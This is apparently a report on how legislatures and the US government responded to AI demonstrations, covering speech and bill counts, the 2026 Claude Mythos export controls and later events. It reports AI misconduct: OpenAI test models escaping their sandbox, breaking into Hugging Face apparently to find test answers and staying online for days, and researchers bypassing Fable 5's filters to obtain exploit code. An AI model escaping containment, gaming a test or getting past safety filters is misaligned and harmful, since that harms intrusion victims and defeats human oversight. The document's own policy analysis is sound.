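Speeches about AI and work accounted for roughly three-fifths of the growth. The share of AI speeches that dealt with jobs, skills, productivity or working conditions rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying these figures by AI's share of everything said gives a rise in speeches on AI and work from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of the total. The speakers mostly wanted to promote AI. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 per cent were investment or help with adoption, 21.8 per cent regulation or restriction, 20.6 per cent training, and 2.3 per cent compensation for people who lose out.

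Stanford HAI's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, covers more countries with a cruder measure. Its 2025 policy chapter, *Policy and Governance*, reports 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. The 2024 total was more than nine times the 2016 total, which must have been about 200. Mentions therefore grew by about a third a year on average between 2016 and 2023, and by 21.3 per cent in 2024. Chueri and Törnberg found more than 19,000 speeches in fewer countries over little more than three years, so the AI Index must count in much larger units, perhaps whole sittings. If so, a day with one remark about AI may count the same as a day with a long debate on it.

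### Bills, laws and hearings

Legislative activity is recorded more formally, but researchers mostly publish it as yearly totals, which are hard to compare with a launch on the last day of November. The figures in the table come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*; *AI policy how are governments responding*, a summary of the 2026 edition by the law firm Burges Salmon; and the survey paper *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*.

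| Count | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed by US states | 1 in 2016; fewer than 10 in 2020 | 49 in 2023; 131 in 2024; 150 in 2025 | Stanford HAI; Burges Salmon |
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 88 in 2022 | 181 in 2023 | *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* |
| Witnesses on AI at congressional hearings | 5 in 2017 | 102 in 2025 | Stanford HAI |

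State laws increased at least fivefold between 2020 and 2023, but those two totals don't show how much of the increase came before ChatGPT. The later growth is more informative because the largest annual rise, 82 laws, came in 2024, in the second round of legislative sessions after the launch. Most state legislatures open in January, so a legislator who first took an interest in AI in December 2022 had only a few weeks to prepare a bill for 2023. The 2024 rise came even though four states, including Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Growth then slowed to about 15 per cent in 2025.

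*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that by 2026 nearly every state with a legislature in session had introduced bills on AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which published the report, represents technology companies that want one national approach, so it has a reason to stress how much the states are doing. Its finding nevertheless agrees with the AI Index. The count of states can hardly go any higher, so only the number of bills or their content could show further growth.

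The doubling of bills in Congress probably overstates the effect of the launch. Unpassed bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, and members introduce far more bills in the first year than in the second. The 88 bills were introduced in the second year of one Congress and the 181 in the first year of the next. Comparing 2023 with 2021, which was also a first year, would remove that difference.

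The number of witnesses grew twentyfold, but Stanford HAI's headline figures cover only the first and last years, and many other things happened in between, including DeepSeek R1. Industry's share of witnesses nearly tripled, from 13 to 37 per cent, making it the largest group, while the academic share fell to 15 per cent. The 13 per cent cannot be the 2017 figure, because one of that year's five witnesses would already be 20 per cent, so it presumably comes from another year or a longer period. The 37 per cent is close to industry's share of witnesses in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings.

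National laws on AI are still rare. The United States enacted 25 between 2016 and 2025, the most of any country in the G20 group of large economies, and South Korea came second with 17. To find them, researchers search legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", analyse the texts with AI and check the results by hand. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) warns that the total does not measure importance, because one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. Each law counts once, however many provisions on AI it contains, so the general AI law that South Korea passed in 2025 adds no more to its total than a minor amendment would.

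Federal agencies were more active than Congress. The number of US federal regulations on AI rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given many agencies tasks to complete within months, which may explain much of the increase. If so, ChatGPT affected these regulations mainly through the order.

### Whether the public or Congress moves first

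Counts can also help trace how a demonstration reaches politicians. Ordinary people may notice it first, and politicians may follow them. Daniel Schiff (2024) tested this possibility in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using weekly data from January 2017 to December 2019. The data covered 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets on AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles.

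Schiff first used ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past, to test whether adding a second series improves the prediction. In weeks when the public's tweets were one standard deviation above normal, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than usual, an increase of 22.4 per cent over a baseline of 6.7. (Their total of 1,477 over three years suggests a baseline nearer 9.5, which would make the increase 16 per cent.) A similar rise in New York Times coverage went with 13.1 per cent more tweets from Congress. A rise in tweets from Congress went with only 2.4 per cent more from the public.

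These models measure relationships within the same week, so they cannot show whose attention changed first. Schiff therefore added a vector autoregression, which predicts each of the three series from the previous two weeks of all three. The public's tweets explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress's attention explained none of the variation in the public's.

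The public's tweets also influenced Congress on only one subject, innovation and the economy. Tweets about ethics or competition with other countries had no reliable effect. Yet in those three years ethics went from almost none of Congress's tweets on AI to about half, and competition to about a quarter, while the public's interest in ethics grew only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. On this evidence, the public affected how much members of Congress talked about AI but had little effect on how they framed it.

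Schiff warns against reading the results as causal, since the models leave out focusing events. He thinks this is less of a problem for the public and Congress because the influence runs in one direction. That argument is not very convincing, because a demonstration might excite software engineers on the day and members of Congress a week or two later. The models would then show the public leading Congress even if the two groups paid no attention to each other. Adding a variable for the weeks of known demonstrations, such as GPT-2's in February 2019, would be a fair test. People who use the hashtag #AI are also mostly not ordinary voters, whose views opinion polls measure better.

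In Sweden, politicians did not follow the public debate closely after ChatGPT. Bruinsma and colleagues found that opinion articles about AI increased sharply from January 2023, especially those on near-term risks such as biased systems and lost jobs. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. No politician wrote about long-term risks, and most of the politicians' articles did not argue about risk at all. (The paper's breakdown by type of risk contains only 12 articles by politicians, but the pattern is the same.)

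Opinion pages may understate how much politicians discuss AI, because politicians can also speak in parliament, while professors have few better outlets. But Bruinsma and colleagues also describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI, and suggest that the EU had taken over the important decisions. If so, a demonstration can get heavy newspaper coverage in a country whose politicians have little reason to respond, because the power to act is elsewhere.

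### Decay or a new level

Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that interest falls once people learn what a solution would cost. The wave of attention that followed AlphaGo roughly fits this pattern. Coverage in leading newspapers peaked around 2018 and then declined, and *A tale of two controversies* notes that public attention to AI had come in distinct waves well before ChatGPT. The cycle fits legislators in Washington and London less well, because their mentions of AI were still rising in 2020, after newspaper coverage had begun to fall.

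Legislative attention to AI has not declined so far in any series since ChatGPT's launch. Speeches in the 33 parliaments, mentions in the 75 countries and laws in the American states were all higher in the latest year than in the first full year after the launch. A simple version of Downs's theory would predict a fall rather than these three years of growth, although he never said how long each stage should last. The evidence on news is more limited because the series by Ryazanov and colleagues stops in May 2023, when coverage had had only six months to fade.

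Attention to AI may have persisted for at least two reasons. Companies may keep releasing new models that renew attention that had begun to fade. Or AI may have become an ordinary subject because people now use it at work and at school, so politicians would discuss it even without another launch. Monthly data could distinguish these explanations, but yearly averages cannot. If new releases sustain attention, it should jump after each big release and decline before the next, whereas the spread of the technology should produce a smoother rise. The growing share of speeches about work weakly supports the second explanation, since parliaments discuss jobs every week.

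Counts of political text may also be growing because chatbots make questions, speeches and bills easier to write, whatever politicians are paying attention to. Members of the Irish lower house submitted some 50,000 parliamentary questions, on all subjects, in the first seven months of one year, up from just over 40,400 in the same months of the year before. The Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* reports that the increase has drawn attention to politicians' use of AI to write questions. Shares of all texts, such as those Chueri and Törnberg use, are a safer measure than raw totals.

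Congress has given AI far more attention than its results reflect. It heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, and members kept debating the subject through 2026, with some warnings that it threatened humanity's existence. In late September 2026, as the Senate began its last week before the midterm elections, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a weak measure on electricity costs.

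## Claude Mythos and US policy in 2026

Donald Trump's administration spent its first year arguing against the kind of AI oversight it then introduced within three months in 2026, while Congress kept debating AI and passed little. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled human experts at breaking into software. By the end of June, Trump had signed an order inviting companies to show their strongest models to the government early, and the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and then lifted them.

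### The position before April

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Vance made his remark about "hand-wringing" in Paris three weeks later. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In spring 2026, administration officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

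On 20 March the White House published a framework for AI legislation. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, it aimed to give American companies largely free rein so that they would stay ahead of Chinese ones. But one clause called for agencies to have the "technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and what those capabilities meant for national security.

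CAISI was already doing some of that work. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models. The administration opposed binding rules but had never stopped testing models, so the later reversal looks larger when compared with its opposition to rules and smaller when compared with its testing.

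### What Anthropic announced

In March, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos that posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners*, 2026). Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model, had in a few weeks found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos found nearly all of them without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five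 million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

Developers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many of the others, the company published only cryptographic fingerprints, which would let it later prove it had known about them without helping attackers in the meantime.

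Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, received it to search for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use. By late April, the roughly 50 users included the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

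### From a bank meeting to a cancelled ceremony

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) dates the meeting to Tuesday 7 April. GZERO Media dates it to 10 April, about when the public learned of it. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. The meeting was called at short notice, but most of them were already in Washington for another one.

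Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Without that head start, officials could hardly have read the announcement, judged its importance and assembled five bank chiefs in one day. Mythos therefore fails Birkland's condition that officials and the public should learn of a focusing event together. The speed of the government's reaction should also be measured from those briefings, but the story does not give their dates.

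Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision.

On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House, which was seeking wider access to the model. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of roughly 120, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. Officials cited security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve both the government and new customers. The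 company replied that "compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order that could create a formal government review of new models. The next day CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed. Within days someone told CAISI's staff to take the announcement off its website without giving a reason, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

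Officials were contradicting one another in public by then. Hassett said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug" (the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before sale). The White House chief of staff and Sacks, who still advised Trump informally through a council, distanced themselves from this, and Hassett then said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Officials also disagreed over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico described three camps, including one around Sacks that favoured innovation and one around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models.

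The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order, according to Semafor, while OpenAI had supported it. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump himself said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026). Framing AI as an international competition had helped AI budgets and export controls after AlphaGo and DeepSeek, but here it worked against a safety measure.

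### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version twelve days later as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a secret process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, and a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models". Under the secret process, the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as covered.

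Under the White House order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Many reports instead described the 30 days as coming before a public launch. A company following the framework in full would show the government its model before the first outside customers saw it, and perhaps long before the public did. The order sets no minimum period of access.

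Tech Policy Press compared the signed order with the May draft and found that the draft had set a review limit of 90 days, 60 days longer than the final version. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. After the cancelled ceremony, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) said that a few telephone calls had been enough to stop even an order so deferential to the industry.

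The rest of the order was about defence. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Other agencies were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, and prosecutors were to prioritise crimes committed with AI.

Platformer wrote in May that the industry faced something very like the system under Biden. Trump's June order was considerably weaker. Biden's order had made reporting compulsory for developers of the largest models, while Trump's relied on their agreement.

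On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. That was more than twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the expansion to weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the government, so officials had presumably dropped their objection.

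### The restriction of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected partners for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5, which had filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests, went to everyone. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick placing both under export controls.

Accounts of what the letter restricted differ. Rinehart (2026) writes in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* that it restricted all access to the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick's letter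 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

The letter required a licence both to send the models abroad and to give foreigners access to them inside the United States. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the country. Americans at home could therefore still use both models, but the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and, read literally, an American logging in from Paris.

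Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Rinehart's wording fits this result, but the government had not ordered a cutoff for everyone.

| Date | Licence needed for Mythos 5 | Licence needed for Fable 5 | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | For any foreign person or any destination abroad | The same | Nobody, by Anthropic's decision |
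| 26 June | As before, except for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | Unchanged | Listed American organisations could get Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | None | None | From 1 July, the public could use Fable 5 again; Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners |

Researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, triggered the restriction by finding a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, several found the same flaws, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department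 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back.

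OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

### Did Mythos cause the reversal?

Platformer attributed the change to Mythos. (The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.) The dates support this explanation for the June order. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach. That work would have begun about 21 April, two weeks after the announcement and four days after Amodei's visit. Fortune (2026) also reported that the White House took up the order after the model's debut, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's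 stance*, writes that Mythos partly inspired the May draft.

The order's contents are better evidence than its timing that Mythos prompted it. Its system for assessing models covers only their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention biological weapons, which Biden's order covered, or jobs or electricity prices. If the administration had grown more worried about AI in general, it would probably have written a broader order.

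The change also went against what the president and his advisers wanted. Before Mythos, Trump had shown no wish to review frontier models, whereas South Korea's officials had already wanted a bigger AI budget before AlphaGo's match. Regulators elsewhere reacted just as quickly, which American party politics cannot explain. The Bank of Canada discussed the risk with the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

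The main evidence on the other side comes from a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, who said that a testing framework was in the works before Mythos came out. But that framework was for Pentagon-led testing of models used by federal, state and local governments, and was separate from the review of new models. It may still have influenced the role that the June order gave the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

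The testing agreements of 5 May are weaker evidence of Mythos's influence than their date suggests. NIST's notice doesn't mention Mythos and describes the agreements as extensions of existing partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Mythos may have sped up the signing, but CAISI would probably have sought these agreements anyway.

Voters had also been turning against AI. GZERO Media cited polls in which only a minority viewed AI favourably, and described anger at data centres over energy bills. Fortune reported that much of Trump's base favoured regulation. Public opinion may have made it easier for him to sign the order, but it doesn't explain the order's subject well, since few voters were complaining about flaws in operating systems. The changes between the May draft and the June order also favoured the industry rather than voters.

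Around the beginning of March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence at the bank meeting showed that the concern went beyond this dispute. Hostility towards Anthropic also can't explain why the government asked OpenAI to limit its release.

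The quarrel is harder to rule out as a factor in the letter of 12 June. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order, backed by threats of criminal penalties, after Fable had launched. Anthropic got the order even though American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. The only reason for the different treatment may be that the Amazon report arrived when Fable was already public. Nobody outside the government can tell, because Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter.

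The infighting of May explains why the order took eight weeks and came out weaker, but it doesn't count against Mythos as the cause. It matters more that officials would have faced the same ability about a month later without Anthropic's announcement. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Officials might have paid less attention, though, if the ability had arrived as one feature of an ordinary product. On this reading, the announcement brought the response forward by some weeks, but it probably had more effect on the form of the response, because it presented the ability as a danger from the start.

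### Why officials could act

GPT-2 also came with a warning in 2019, but the government did almost nothing about it. One difference is that the danger in 2026 was more specific. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be used to mass-produce misleading news, which no one is specifically responsible for preventing. A model that can find ways into bank computers is a problem for the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and they knew whom to contact, although no attack using Mythos had taken place.

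Officials also had evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. Several partners had been using the model for weeks before the announcement, and by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Software companies could confirm a flaw by reproducing it and then had to fix it, whereas in 2019 legislators could do little with GPT-2 except read samples that OpenAI had picked. The confirmation was not fully independent, because Anthropic chose the partners and paid for much of their use of the model. CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, still had no access in April.

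Finally, the officials already had, or believed they had, legal powers to act. Bessent and Powell could summon the banks they supervise without a new law. CAISI could test any model a company agreed to share. Commerce could send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chipmaking equipment and semiconductors to China, according to Just Security, an online law journal.

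Congress had no tool that worked as quickly. After the restriction, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers within eight days.

Of these three differences, the government's existing powers probably had the most influence on what it did, and the other two on whether it acted at all. The senators who heard Altman in 2023 would have needed a new law to act, while Commerce restricted Anthropic's models with a letter. The choice of that tool caused much of the trouble that followed.

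### Ad hoc control and the government's defence

Many critics of the June restriction, including Anthropic, wanted more oversight. On 10 June Amodei called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders. In its statement two days later, the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because no developer can block every way around its safeguards.

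The legal objection is that using a chatbot is not an export. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model never leaves Anthropic's control. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was outside the export rules. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his letter applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

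The Commerce Department might respond that access can amount to export because a foreign company could query a model millions of times and train its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

The House members' letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether other available models had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged them all by one standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. Rinehart saw the beginning of an informal licensing system, in which companies can release models only if they meet standards that officials set in secret. In May, Platformer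 had reported a related worry that the administration might use reviews to punish models it considered "woke" or to extract favours.

US allies also had reason to complain. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. On 5 June, a week before the restriction, Trump had signed a directive to prevent suppliers from switching off AI that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then compelled Anthropic to switch off AI for America's allies.

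Some commentators partly blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that Amodei had reaped what he sowed by frightening people. This accusation raises the question of why the company publicised Mythos as it did.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter was sent. Kessler would not confirm this, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that such private letters don't need to be reviewed by several departments, as licence applications do, and that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models.

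Mayer Brown's reading also helps the government's case. Commerce used the tools it had against what it regarded as a serious threat, and could still write more precise rules afterwards. The best argument for this approach is speed. Fable had been public for three days, and if the bypass had given access to Mythos's full abilities, a formal rulemaking would have come months too late.

The weakness in Kessler's defence is that the government published no evaluation, so nobody could compare it with Anthropic's finding that older models could do the same things. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the risk was smaller than the letter implied. Even if an emergency order was justified, the government did not need to withhold its reasons or apply a rule written for military intelligence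 to Canadian office workers.

At the same hearing Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company cooperate when the June order was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. The order rules out compulsory approval of new models, but companies that saw Anthropic lose its newest products for 18 days may not feel free to refuse the procedure.

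## Demonstrations compared with incidents and insider warnings

In July, the month Kessler testified, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. In September a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI could soon kill everyone. In November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI. Within about four months, American politicians faced an incident, an insider warning and a display of ability with no evident threat. The same president and Congress held office throughout, so a change of government can't explain the different reactions, as it might for GPT-2 and ChatGPT. But the events came so close together that people who reacted to the September warning would still have remembered the July incident.

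### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. The company had relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model to test how well they could hack. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to a letter to OpenAI published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), the agent spent more than four days on the internet and targeted a second company, and OpenAI seems to have learned of the intrusion days after it happened.

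The break-in had a victim, so unlike ChatGPT's launch, it meets Birkland's harm condition without any appeal to future harms. The harm was modest, as the models stole data and got into some accounts on other services. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot" in Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Some security experts had long thought that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

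People with opposite aims could use the event, as they could after Three Mile Island. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted fewer restrictions on models. American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, since studying an attack looks much like preparing one, and the company had used a Chinese model instead. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, concluded that American policy should support open models able to compete with China's.

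Most members of Congress who responded wanted more control over developers. Within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing. Four formal steps followed in the next three weeks.

| Date | Step | Backers | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | 2 House members: Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Power for the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a dangerous model |
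| 23 July | Bill on security audits | 6 House members from both parties | Independent audits of the most powerful models, by auditors whom the Commerce Department accredits |
| 31 July | Letter to OpenAI | 2 House members: Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat), who lead the subcommittee on cybersecurity | A briefing |
| 10 August | Letter to OpenAI | 29 House members, all Democrats | The logs of the incident, and answers to 23 numbered questions by 24 August |

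Reuters reported the two bills in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the request for a briefing. Ramirez signed both letters, so at most 38 of the House's 435 members put their names to any of these steps. The August letter also said Congress must hold hearings and conduct a full investigation, but a letter from minority-party members cannot compel either.

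The bills came too quickly to be entirely new. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a detailed text for the Kill Switch Act. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Officials could step in if, for example, a model tried to evade a shutdown order or an incident killed ten people. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million for each day of violation. Lieu and Moran probably had much of this text ready before 21 July.

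Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, acted as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do, using the incident to promote a proposal he already had. Before OpenAI's disclosure, he had suggested that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing. Afterwards, he said the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing".

The White House did little in public. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and monitored the situation. On 4 August officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review models before launch, and kept the details private. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) presents the talks as following a series of incidents. But the June order had given agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a framework for these reviews,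 so the meeting would probably have happened even without the break-in.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he had quit, giving up his shares, and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One, Evan Hubinger, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

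Coxon's warning was not new information. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hinton and others had warned of extinction in 2023. Yet eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, credits Coxon with setting off the alarm. The petition had far more names behind it, but its request was conditional and concerned a future mechanism. Coxon gave a deadline and spoke out to his own detriment, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-serving. Congress's approaching return from its summer recess may also have helped.

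Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Their proposals had little in common. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Lieu promoted his July bill again, while Moran, its co-sponsor, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. On 14 September, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the next recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

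The most radical bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. He had announced it with Casar in the week of Coxon's post. It would permanently ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI far more capable than any human, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The bill was published on 23 September, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

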